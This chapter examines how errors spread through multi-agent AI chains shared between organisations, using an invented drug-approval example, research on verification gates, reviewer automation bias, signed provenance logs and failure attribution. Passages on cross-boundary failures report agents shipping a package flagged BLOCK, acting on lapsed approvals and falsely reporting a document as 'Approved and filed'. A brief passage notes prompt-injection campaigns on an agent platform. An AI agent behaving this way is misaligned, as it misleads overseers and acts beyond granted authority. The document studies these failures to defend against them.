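The drug maker can't test the regulator's system by planting false figures in a real submission, but it can have several commercial models condense its own summary and see which findings disappear. If they all drop the liver warning, the regulator's system may well drop it too, since language models tend to make the same mistakes.

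## Placing automatic checks and human review

An organisation can use an estimate of 20 wrong figures per dossier to decide how much checking it needs, but not where to put the checks. It can place gates at the handoffs, where software stops or corrects data before the next system uses it. Other options are to check only the finished product or to have people do the checking. One recent experiment compared gates with a final check, though its design does not support its most striking claim.

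### The Hallucination Snowball experiment

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tracked planted errors to the end of a chain of four agents. The first agent, the Researcher, extracted figures from companies' financial filings. The Analyst calculated changes and ratios, the Writer turned these into a short report, and the Reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each later agent saw only the text from the agent before it.

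The chain worked through 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with expert-confirmed answers. After the Researcher finished, software planted two or three errors per question, 346 in all, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In an example from Singh and Pawar, the Researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst then calculates an increase of 8.3%, the Writer attributes it to supply chain problems, and the Reviewer approves the report because it has no filing to check against.

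The first test measured how many planted errors two detectors found after each stage. One was a language model, GPT-4o, which judged the text without any sources. The other was a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Errors found after | Language model | Number-matching program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
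| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Another test compared three versions of the chain, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. In the second, a program compared the numbers in the final report with reference values. In the third, the same program ran at all three handoffs, marking wrong values and passing the corrections to the next agent.

| | No check | End check | Gate at each handoff |
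|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

### Whether timing made the difference

Singh and Pawar's comparison can't support their conclusion that when an organisation checks matters more than whether it checks. The end check only flagged errors in a finished report and couldn't change it, so the 2.3-point difference from having no check is probably variation between runs. A fairer comparison would let the end check send the report back with the right numbers. In the first test, the number-matching program still found 67.1% of the errors after the last stage, so such a check might have removed many of them.

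The last gate also looks weaker than it was, because the earlier gates had already removed most of the planted errors. Singh and Pawar infer that almost 90% of errors are beyond recovery by that point, since the last gate flagged only 10.7% of the planted errors, but that percentage counts the errors already removed. The decline from gate to gate is gentler when each gate's result is divided by the share of planted errors still in the text.

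| | Planted errors still in the text | Flagged by the gate | Approximate share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gate | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Second gate | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Third gate | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The gates largely caught the same errors, as expected given that all three ran the same program against the same reference values. If each gate had missed errors independently, the three together would have missed 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6% and caught 89.4%, but they caught only 76.9%. The first gate caught about 261 of the 346 errors, and the other two added only about five. However, the software planted errors only after the first stage, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well later gates would catch mistakes by the Analyst or the Writer.

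Real chains may also lack reference values. The drug maker has a reference value for a patient's ALT only if it can see the instrument's report. The models are old by late 2026, and the planted errors were large. The gates accepted anything within 2% of the right value, so many small mistakes would have passed.

Checking early still makes sense, because an error is easiest to find while its source is at hand. Suppose the laboratory's agent copies an ALT of 96 U/L as 126. A program that can read the instrument's report can find this immediately. Once the contractor's agent has counted the patient among those above 120, the dossier reports 12 of 200 instead of 11, and nobody can tell from that total which patient was miscounted. The first check should therefore come just before individual readings are turned into totals or sentences.

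*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The researchers had a language model trace the cause of each failure, and the original fault typically entered about 18% of the way through the run. The model's labels may contain errors, but in 88 of the runs the researchers could compare them with the step that people had marked as decisive. In 37 of those 88, the model placed the fault earlier than people had.

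In about a third of the cases that Singh and Pawar's gates caught, the next agent removed the wrong value but didn't insert the right one. This left gaps in the reports and probably explains some of the lower consistency score. Where possible, a gate should put the correct value into the data rather than rely on the next agent to follow a note.

### Kinds of gate and what each one misses

| Gate | Example from the drug approval | Main cost | Blind spot |
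|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | Reject an ALT of 2.1 U/L | Experts have to write and update the rules | Plausible wrong values, such as 162 instead of 126 |
| Comparison with source data | Match each reading to the instrument's report | Access to data that another organisation may hold | Errors in the source, and right numbers with the wrong definition |
| A second language model | Compare the word "mild" with the liver table | A model call for each check, and time to examine its objections | Mistakes that both models tend to make |
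| Final output against the original task | Confirm that the summary covers every required safety finding | Late discovery, so more work to redo | A wrong answer to the right question |

Rules are the obvious first check because a program can apply them to every figure almost instantly, but they miss wrong values that look normal.

Comparing the data with its source closes much of that gap. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value. Comparison is harder between organisations because the recipient may not have access to the source. If the laboratory won't share its instruments' reports, it can run the comparison itself before sending the file. As in Robodebt, a perfect match proves only that the figure was copied correctly.

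A second model can judge sentences, which the first two gates can't, but it needs the source too. When Singh and Pawar had four models look for the planted errors in the Researcher's text without the filings, the models found between 51% and 87% of them. They found more of the wrong percentages (71% to 98%) than of the wrong dollar amounts (49% to 86%), presumably because a large company's costs would still look plausible if they were 20% higher. A better model doesn't solve this problem. The checker may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text, since language models often share mistakes.

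Checking the output against the original task catches a different kind of failure, in which every figure is right but a requirement has been lost. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) describes a question about crocodiles in Florida where one system lost a condition of the task, while another kept it and answered correctly. The second system had a verifier, but its recorded check covered only the format and the consistency of the reasoning. The system may have succeeded because of how its agents passed the evidence along.

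An organisation can combine early and late checks. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026), a system for writing software, automatically checks the specification, the plan and the list of tasks before any agent writes code, and runs ordinary software tests at the end. The drug maker could similarly check the outline of its summary against the regulator's requirements before its agent starts drafting.

### When gates stop correct work

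A gate that raises false alarms can do more harm than good. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested a commercial system of rule-based gates that her own company develops. The trials used planted errors in six kinds of simulated work, including insurance claims and hospital triage. The gates made some useful catches, such as a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810.

Elina then read the records of all 94 times the gates stopped a chain. Of these stops, 45 caught planted errors, 13 caught genuine ones, and one was a justified request for help. The other 35, or 37%, were false alarms. Most came from a fault that carried a stricter setting over from earlier trials. In eight cases the gate treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient with no known allergies, as missing data.

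The first version of the paper counted many of these false alarms as successes, because some of the scoring programs gave full marks for any early stop. Elina corrected this and withdrew the claim that the gates improved all six kinds of work. With false alarms counted as failures, chains with gates scored worse than chains without them in four of the six. She has since fixed the faults but has not yet repeated the live trials.

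False alarms can also outnumber real ones when the gate itself is accurate. Suppose a gate flags 90% of wrong figures and 1% of right ones. The number of flags then depends on how many errors there are:

| Wrong figures per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | about 10 | 35% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 10 | 85% |

As the chain improves, most flags become false alarms, and the people who handle them may learn to dismiss them all. So an organisation should first test a new automatic check on old files, or let it issue warnings without blocking any data, and count both the errors it misses and the correct figures it flags.

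### Gates that agents cannot skip

Recent evidence gives little reason to expect capable agents to check each other without being forced to. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, each with private documents and tools. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim only when the surrounding software made them.

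Agents also failed to act on problems they had found. In one scenario, a security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. Wang and Wen's team found a similar pattern in the failed runs they examined. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error. This last result is partly a selection effect, because a run in which a warning worked would probably not have failed.

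Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automatic labelling and make no claim about how often each failure occurs. Even so, the check should be built into the software that carries the data, so that a file that fails doesn't reach the next system. If the contractor's agent only receives a warning, it may continue. The partners also need to agree whose check can stop the file and who can release it.

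### How much people can check

Organisations can easily calculate how much their reviewers can check, and should do so before promising that a person will review the output. Suppose the contractor serves many drug makers and its agent produces 10,000 figures a day. A reviewer who spends five hours a day checking, at a minute per figure, can check 300. The contractor would need 34 reviewers to check everything. With two, it could check 6%.

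Having them look only at what the gates flag may still be too much. With the gate described above and an error rate of 2%, there would be about 280 flags a day. At five minutes each, the work takes:

280 × 5 ÷ 60 = about 23 hours

The two reviewers have ten hours a day between them. Either the queue grows by about 160 flags a day, or they spend about two minutes on each flag instead of five. Shorter reviews are harder to notice than a growing queue because the reviewers still sign every flag.

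Random samples are a cheaper way to find out whether something is wrong. At an error rate of 2%, the chance that a sample of 150 figures contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.98^150 = 0.95

Checking a sample of 150 figures from a dossier of 1,000 takes two and a half hours, instead of almost 17 for the whole dossier. But if the dossier contains 20 errors, the sample would include only about three of them, and the other 17 or so would remain among the 850 figures nobody checked. Correcting only the errors in the sample hardly improves the dossier. To benefit from the sample, the organisation should hold back the dossier, find the cause of each error and check every figure that the same cause could have affected. If there is no obvious common cause, it has to check the rest.

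A sample can be smaller if the organisation knows how figures depend on each other. In the earlier example of 50 groups that each depend on one input, the reviewer can find every wrong input by checking one figure from each group, or 50 in total. This finds only errors in the inputs, so she should also check some figures at random.

An organisation can also aim its checks where an error would do the most damage. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) proposes software that splits each message into separate claims, passes those that follow from confirmed facts and blocks those that contradict them. Depending on its budget, the organisation can skip the uncertain claims, check all of them, or check only those from influential agents such as summarisers.

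Choosing cases for human review by how much the agents disagree is riskier. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that agents working from the same wrong source can produce a large majority for a single mistake. A reviewer who sees only close votes would miss such cases.

### Why reviewers miss errors

These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every error she looks at. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Bias in the Loop* by giving 2,784 people recruited online a task much like checking a dossier. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which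 came with a wrong figure.

Participants spent an average of about 55 seconds on each table and judged roughly two thirds of the figures correctly. How many errors they caught depended on the type:

| Error in the figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Right table, but the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Wrong under the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

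The low detection rate for definition errors is the most worrying, because they are also the hardest for software to detect. If 2% of figures are wrong, a reviewer who catches errors at that low rate has only about a 61% chance of finding one in a sample of 150, and would need to check about 480 figures to reach 95%. The wrong cut-off for "raised" in the drug approval would be a definition error. A statistician would probably do better than these participants, who were not experts.

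Some participants also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, and so accepted more wrong ones, but they made fewer unnecessary corrections, so their overall accuracy was no worse. People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only £0.75.

Every participant saw the AI label, so the experiment can't separate trust in AI from the difficulty of the tables. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, far more than in any usable chain, and people may well pay less attention when errors are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment and others as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information. It adds that the effect seems to vary with the task,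 the interface and how accountable people are.

Research on medical decisions suggests that adding a person doesn't always add a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which AI help improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. An organisation therefore can't assume that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone, though the result doesn't prove that the doctors trusted the AI too much.

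According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews, people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's answer. AI explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For the liver count, the reviewer should therefore see the patients' readings and the cut-off first, make her own count, and only then see the 12. A fluent paragraph explaining why 12 is right would be less useful. She should also be able to reject a figure with one click and leave the correction to someone else.

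### Review in name only

People may also approve decisions without looking at the case. Drawing on internal documents and former executives, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had rejected patients' claims without opening their files. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told them. The doctors had the qualifications and authority to decide, but by this account they did not examine the content.

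*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to let them sue Cigna as a group of 3 million. They allege that the insurer unlawfully used an automated tool to deny their claims. The request concerns how the case should proceed, so it doesn't settle whether the denials were unlawful.

An organisation can look for the same problem in its own reviews. If one person approves 200 cases in ten minutes, she has spent an average of three seconds on each, while Beck's participants needed almost a minute for a single number. The organisation can also check whether she opened the source and how often she changes anything. But requiring a minimum reading time would not be enough, because time spent was barely correlated with accuracy in Beck's experiment. Planted errors are a better test, since a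 reviewer can't find them by leaving a file open.

### Steps that nobody can undo

Review matters most just before a step that the organisation can't reverse by itself, such as a payment or a submission to a regulator. The organisation can slow these steps down in three ways, and many of them will need more than one.

**Approval above a threshold.** The agent handles small cases alone and waits for a person to approve large ones. Reid and colleagues note that the software around a model can include such checkpoints. The threshold determines the workload. Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 claims a day, of which 40 exceed €10,000 and 200 exceed €2,000. If each approval takes ten minutes, a €10,000 threshold requires almost seven hours of work a day, and a €2,000 threshold requires about 33.

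A threshold applied to each case separately misses a mistake repeated across many small cases. In the invented Robodebt case, the woman's supposed debt was A$5,850, so a threshold of A$10,000 would have let through her case and many thousands like it. An agent might also split a large payment into smaller ones. The insurer should also limit the daily total, the number of actions and the amount per recipient. Money is the wrong measure for the dossier. There, a person should approve any finding that could change the regulator's decision, however small the number.

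**Checking approval just before acting.** An approval can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents that acted on lapsed approvals, and one that reported a document as "Approved and filed" when its lead agent could find no record of the approval. If a manager approves the dossier on Monday, the contractor corrects the liver table on Tuesday, and the agent submits the new version on Wednesday, the agent has submitted a version that nobody approved. The software that sends the dossier, rather than the agent, should look up the approval and confirm that it covers this exact file and is still valid.

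With **a holding period**, the organisation approves a step but waits before carrying it out, so that late evidence can still stop it. HMRC now does something similar by giving claimants a month to reply before it suspends their payments. The right length depends on how long errors usually take to surface. If the contractor's corrections typically arrive within three days, a hold of one day achieves little. The hold only adds delay unless someone uses the time, for instance to tell the people affected or finish the sample check.

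### Software or tired reviewers

The case for replacing people with well-tested software in much of this work is strong. A program can compare all 10,000 figures with their sources without becoming less accurate over the day. Two reviewers could check only a small share of those figures and would miss some of the errors in the ones they checked. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, three gates added about 0.9 seconds in total, while each agent took three to five seconds.

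The argument is convincing for copying errors in numbers that have a reliable source, and an organisation that still has people check for these errors is wasting their time. It is weaker for definitions, missing context and anything that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. Elina's results also show how much the argument depends on the gates being "well-tested", since even the program that scored the tests was wrong. The hours that software saves are best spent on those harder questions and on checking the gates.

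In the drug approval, the division of work might look like this. The times are invented.

| Point in the chain | Software | People | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the laboratory sends its file | Compares every reading with the instrument's report | An analyst examines the flagged readings | 2 hours |
| Before the contractor sends its tables | Recounts every total from the readings | A statistician approves the cut-offs | 1 hour |
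| Before the drug maker approves the summary | A second model compares each sentence with the tables | The medical writer reads the safety findings and checks 150 random figures | 4.5 hours |
| Before submission | Confirms that the approval covers this version | A manager approves it, and anyone can object during the hold | 2 days |

This adds only seven and a half hours of work and a two-day wait to a project that takes months. In a chain that processes a customer's order in 30 seconds, the same arrangement would be unreasonable. If only 5% of orders need approval and each waits four hours, the average time still rises from 30 seconds to about 12.5 minutes, although 95% of customers notice no difference. A company running such a chain should put most of its effort into gates and reserve human approval for orders it couldn't cancel or refund.

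## Keeping records that trace a fault across organisations

Even a chain with good gates and attentive reviewers will pass on some wrong figures. When someone finds one, the partners have to work out which system, and which organisation behind it, caused the mistake. Researchers call this attribution. It depends on provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and what each system did to it.

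### Why complete logs may not fit together

In the earlier example, the laboratory's agent miscopied an ALT of 96 U/L as 126. The error put patient 0093 above the cut-off of 120, so the dossier reports 12 raised results instead of 11. Three months after the submission, the hospital that ran the trial finds only 11 in its own files and asks the drug maker about the difference.

All three companies logged everything their agents did. According to the drug maker's log, its agent received a 12 and wrote a 12. The contractor's log lists twelve readings above 120. But the laboratory's log identifies each reading by the barcode on the blood sample, while the contractor's uses a row number its agent assigned on import. To find one reading in both logs, someone has to match dates and values by hand, and the companies disagree about the value.

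The laboratory then reruns its agent on the old instrument report, and this time the agent returns 96. The laboratory concludes that the contractor altered the figure. The contractor shows its copy of the file, which contains 126. Either company could have edited its own records, so neither has to accept the other's. The agent's working notes might explain the misreading, but the laboratory treats them as confidential.

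Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. They want partners to share a way of identifying agents and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and each organisation to sign the record of its own agents' actions. They also recommend a contract clause on how to settle disputes, because otherwise each side can insist that its agent acted correctly.

### What to record at each handoff

The laboratory's record for this reading could look like this. All the values are invented, and the hashes (explained below) are shortened.

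| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| record_id | LAB-004417 |
| shared_reference | trial 12, patient 0093, sample 3 |
| sent | 2026-04-04, 09:12 UTC |
| input | instrument report 88213, hash 5e1c… |
| output | ALT 126 U/L, definitions version 2.1 |
| system | extraction agent 2.3, with exact model version and hash of its instructions |
| authority | data agreement 4, valid to 2026-12-31 |
| checks | format: passed; range: passed; comparison with instrument report: not run |
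| approved_by | nobody (automatic release) |
| previous_record | hash c40d… |
| signature | laboratory, key LAB-07 |

Every partner uses the shared reference, so nobody has to match readings by hand. The record also distinguishes a check that passed from one that didn't run. When the contractor's program counts the patients, its own record has to list the 12 readings behind the total, or nobody will be able to trace the total back to them. Reid and colleagues describe a related technique, taint tracing, in which software tags data with its origin and carries the tag through every later stage. If a source turns out to be faulty, the partners can use the tags to find everything that depends on it.

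Records can also be missing. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, suggests a simple measure:

coverage = expected events that have a valid record ÷ all expected events

If the trial's schedule calls for 200 final blood tests and the log contains valid records for 197, coverage is 98.5%. The expected number must come from outside the log. If the laboratory counted only the tests in its own log, it would omit the three missing tests from both the numerator and the denominator and calculate coverage as 100%.

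### How an outsider can check a shared history

With the right preparation, an auditor can check such records without trusting the company that kept them.

1. The partners agree on one exact way to write a record, including the order of the fields, so that everyone's software processes identical text.
2. Software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing 126 to 96 produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically construct a second record with the same one.
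3. The laboratory signs the record with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, but cannot produce one.
4. Each new record includes the hash of the one before. If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the one in the next record.
5. The laboratory could still rewrite its whole log and recalculate every hash. To rule this out, it regularly sends the latest hash to an independent witness, who signs and keeps it.
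6. The auditor recalculates the hashes, checks the signatures and compares the result with the witness's copy.

The auditor doesn't need the whole log to check one record. Software can combine the hashes in pairs, and then keep pairing the results until a single hash represents the entire log. To prove that one record among 1,024 is in the log, the laboratory hands over only that record and ten hashes, so its other customers' records stay private.

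A public key is only a number, so the auditor also needs to know who holds it. An organisation can publish a signed list that ties each agent's key to the organisation, the agent's role and a period of validity. If the laboratory's agent passes work to a subcontractor's agent, it adds a signed statement of what the second agent may do and until when. This statement can't grant more than the first agent was allowed. The organisation has to keep the details of expired and withdrawn keys, because an auditor in three years will need to know whether LAB-07 was valid in April 2026. Identity systems from different suppliers may also be incompatible, which Reid and colleagues list as an open problem.

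### What a valid signature leaves open

Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) built and tested a prototype of such a system, described in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*. For each message, the prototype saves a bundle containing the signature, the proof that the message is in the log, the witness's signature and the sender's authority. A reviewer can check the bundle later without access to any partner's live systems.

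The researchers generated 300 artificial healthcare cases, each with a referral, an MRI order, a result and an insurance claim. The checking software accepted all 1,200 valid bundles. In a separate test, an earlier version of the software rejected all 17 bundles that the researchers had tampered with, for example by changing the message or removing the witness's signature.

Genuine evidence used in the wrong place was harder to catch. The researchers replaced the result a claim relied on with another valid result from the same case and examination. The original software accepted the swap in all 50 tests, and in 50 more when they repeated the experiment. They then added the exact result's hash and its position in the log to the signed part of the claim. The corrected software rejected all 200 wrong references. The drug maker's summary should likewise refer to the exact version of the liver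 table, because "liver table, trial 12" could also match an outdated one.

The records take little time to check and little space to store. Checking a claim took about 0.93 seconds on an ordinary computer, so checking 1,000 would take about 16 minutes, and a typical bundle took up 5 to 7 kilobytes. But the cases were artificial, and the same administration ran both the prototype's witness and the log, so the tests are weak evidence of how the design would work between partners who distrust each other. The design also doesn't protect against stolen keys or collusion between the parties who produce the evidence.

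Brömme lists what each kind of evidence can support, but does not test anything. The limits he sets largely agree with those that Alshammari and Bahsi set for their system.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash | Whether the content is true |
| Signature | The holder of this key signed this record | Whether the signer was honest, or the action took place |
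| Witnessed log | The record existed by a certain time | Whether other events are missing |
| Signed receipt | The recipient's system accepted the message | Whether anyone read or understood it |
| Proof of authority | The agent was allowed to act | Whether it did the work correctly |
| Recorded approval | Someone approved this version | Whether she understood it |

The laboratory's record of 126 would therefore pass all these checks. The signature on the record prevents the laboratory from denying that it sent 126, but only the instrument's report can show that the number is wrong.

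### A blockchain or an ordinary shared log

A blockchain is a log that many computers copy and extend under common rules, so that no single operator can rewrite it. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that blockchains suit open networks, where agents come and go and their owners share no identity provider, audit system or means of payment. Agents could carry credentials that any participant can verify, and programs on the blockchain could enforce permissions or release payments. But Zhu and colleagues accept that a blockchain can't determine whether information is true or whether an agent's reasoning is correct.

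The drug maker, the laboratory and the contractor already know each other and have contracts. With an ordinary log and an independent witness, they could tell whether anyone had changed a record, which is most of what they need. A public blockchain would add fees and reveal some information about the timing and volume of their work. A blockchain would make more sense for a marketplace where hundreds of participants come and go and can't agree on anyone to run the log.

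As a compromise, the partners can keep an ordinary log and publish one hash of it a day, on a blockchain or through a timestamping service. This costs little and reveals little, but it proves only that a record existed by the end of that day.

### The same wrong figure with joined records

With joined records, the partners can trace the 12 in four steps.

1. The drug maker's record for the sentence in the summary leads to the exact version of the contractor's table.
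2. The contractor's record lists the 12 readings it counted. A comparison with the hospital's 11 patients leaves patient 0093.
3. That entry refers to record LAB-004417, which contains 126 and the laboratory's signature. The contractor therefore received the wrong value and did not create it.
4. The laboratory shows an auditor instrument report 88213. Its hash matches the one in the record, and the page gives the value as 96.

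The laboratory's agent introduced the error, and this conclusion holds whatever the agent produces if it is run again. The record also shows that the comparison with the instrument report did not run. The partners can search for other readings that the same agent version sent without this comparison, and check those first. If the instrument had been wrong, the partners could have traced the error back only as far as its report, and would have needed a new blood test or other medical evidence.

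### How well software can find the fault

This trace was easy because each system handled the figure once and in a fixed form. Finding a mistake by hand takes much longer when agents exchange dozens of free-text messages, so researchers have tried to automate the search. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled the agent and the step responsible. Their data set, Who&When, has become the standard test of such tools.

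| Method and data | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best method of Zhang and colleagues, on Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA, on Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, on 300 runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The higher figures come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose method scored best of the eight compared. DeFA first works out which earlier steps each step relied on. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their content came from and how later steps used it, and looks for the single correction that would have turned the failure into a success. In one case, one agent retrieved a table of film rankings and another missed *Demon Slayer* when comparing two lists, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the error to the comparison.

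Most of the improvement in finding the step seems to come from the method. When Deng and colleagues gave the same recent models the whole log at once, the models found the right step in only 15% to 18% of cases. DeFA still named the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the Who&When cases.

The scores on Who&When Pro are probably too optimistic. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the developers of this larger data set made each failure by inserting one error into a successful run. This makes the correct answer certain, but it can leave clues to where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in runs from one system, the agent's written reasoning always stopped at the inserted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time.

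Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, mainly because there are fewer agents than steps. In one set of 578 runs described in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a run had 12.8 steps on average but only three agents. A tool can also pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, if that agent acted more than once. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore calls agent accuracy the coarser measure. In the 121 Who&When cases used in *POIROT* (2026), which had two to four agents each, even a random guess would name the right agent about 36% of the time. Knowing the agent may be enough for a dispute between companies, but an engineer who has to repair the fault needs to know the step.

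Tracing a fault also depends on which records are available. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with full records of each agent's inputs and outputs. With these records, their method identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With only the outputs, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Investigators face the same limitation when a partner shares only its agents' outputs. When the researchers had full records and could also rerun the system from a suspected step, they found the right step in 33.3% of cases.

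### Failures with no single cause

Some failures have no single correct diagnosis. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 runs. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. If an agent starts by trying to write code, an expert who expects it to search the web first will see a mistake, while another will see a reasonable attempt.

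The rules for assigning blame differ too. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure, which for patient 0093 is the laboratory's misreading. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake and it could still have done so. If the contract required the contractor to compare every reading with the instrument's report, they would blame the contractor. Both answers are useful because the laboratory has a faulty agent and the contractor missed a check.

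A paper by In and colleagues suggests asking a model several times what caused a fault and collecting its different explanations, which often matched those of different experts. An organisation can use the list to decide what to investigate first, then check each suspicion against the signed records. Who has to pay for the mistake is a separate legal question.

### Trade secrets and personal data

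The inputs most useful to investigators may include a supplier's instructions to its agent, other customers' data and patients' medical details, so a company has good reasons to share as little as possible, at least until something goes wrong.

One solution is for each organisation to keep the sensitive content itself and put only its hash in the shared log. In a dispute, it shows the content to an independent expert, who checks it against the hash. A plain hash doesn't hide a short value, however. Someone who wants to know a patient's ALT can calculate the hash of every whole number from 1 to 5,000 and see which one matches. The laboratory should therefore add a long random string to the value before hashing it, and keep the string private. (A latent message would be of little use even to the expert, since nobody can read it.)

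Reid and colleagues describe two further options. An agent can work with placeholders such as "patient name" while separate software inserts the real values that each recipient is allowed to see. An organisation can also use cryptography to prove a claim, such as that it has enough funds, without revealing its bank balance.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with a log that nobody may change. If the partners keep personal data outside the log, they can delete it when required and leave its hash in place, but they can then no longer prove what the deleted record contained. They should agree in advance how long each keeps the data, and get legal advice on whether the remaining hash counts as personal data. Brömme lists as an open question how outside auditors could carry out checks without exposing sensitive data.

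### Incidents and patterns that no partner can see alone

Joined records help only if someone notices a problem and tells the others. Suppose the laboratory's agent misreads one reading in 2,000, and ten drug makers each receive 1,000 readings a year. Together they will receive five errors a year on average, so most of the companies will see either no errors or a single one that they treat as a slip. If they pool their reports, they may find that all five came from the same page layout.

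Reid and colleagues recommend that agreements between partners require such reports, along with a joint plan for responding to data leaks. A useful report can be short and omit patient data. It could give the record numbers, the agent and model version, the kind of error, the period affected and what the organisation has done so far. The laboratory should send it to every customer that received results from the same agent version, including those that haven't complained. The laboratory may hesitate because it could lose a contract, so the agreement should set a deadline and limit what recipients may do with the information.

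An attack on several organisations can look minor from inside each one. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts at prompt injection in 72 hours, including 60 copies of the same post from a single account. A company whose agent read one of these posts might notice only an odd request to another program. Someone has to compare what happened at several companies to see that the posts were part of a campaign.

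Voluntary reports won't reveal patterns that benefit the participants. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate. Each station's log would have recorded only a program responding to its competitors' prices, and no station had a reason to complain about higher margins. Where agents set prices, the marketplace or a regulator should therefore collect all participants' prices and look for these patterns itself.

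## Settling who is legally responsible

Signed records can show which agent changed a figure, but the law of the country concerned and the contracts between the companies determine which company has to compensate a patient harmed by the change.

### Causing harm, answering for it and paying for it

One party can cause a harm, another can be answerable for it, and a third may have to pay for it. Suppose the contractor's agent in the invented drug approval changes a liver count from 12 to 2. The agent caused the error, but the drug maker has to answer for it because it submitted the dossier and vouched for it. The drug maker's insurer may have to pay, although it never saw the dossier.

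Causing an error, being at fault for it and owing compensation do not always go together. A contractor that took every reasonable precaution may have caused an error without being negligent, and so may owe the patient nothing. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it was careful. Software can cause an error, but nobody can sue it and it has no assets to pay compensation.

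### The problem of many hands

In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why it is hard to hold anyone to account for a computer system that many people have built. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) summarises her argument. Inside a company, no single person makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers build different parts, which often depend on software from elsewhere. When something goes wrong, the person closest to the failure often did not make the decision that led to it.

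Cobbe, Veale and Singh extended this in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) to separate companies linked by flows of data. Each company can see its direct partners but loses sight of those further away, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". The drug maker, for example, knows its contractor but may not know which company supplies the model in the contractor's agent. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have still documented relatively little about how organisations in these chains relate to each other.

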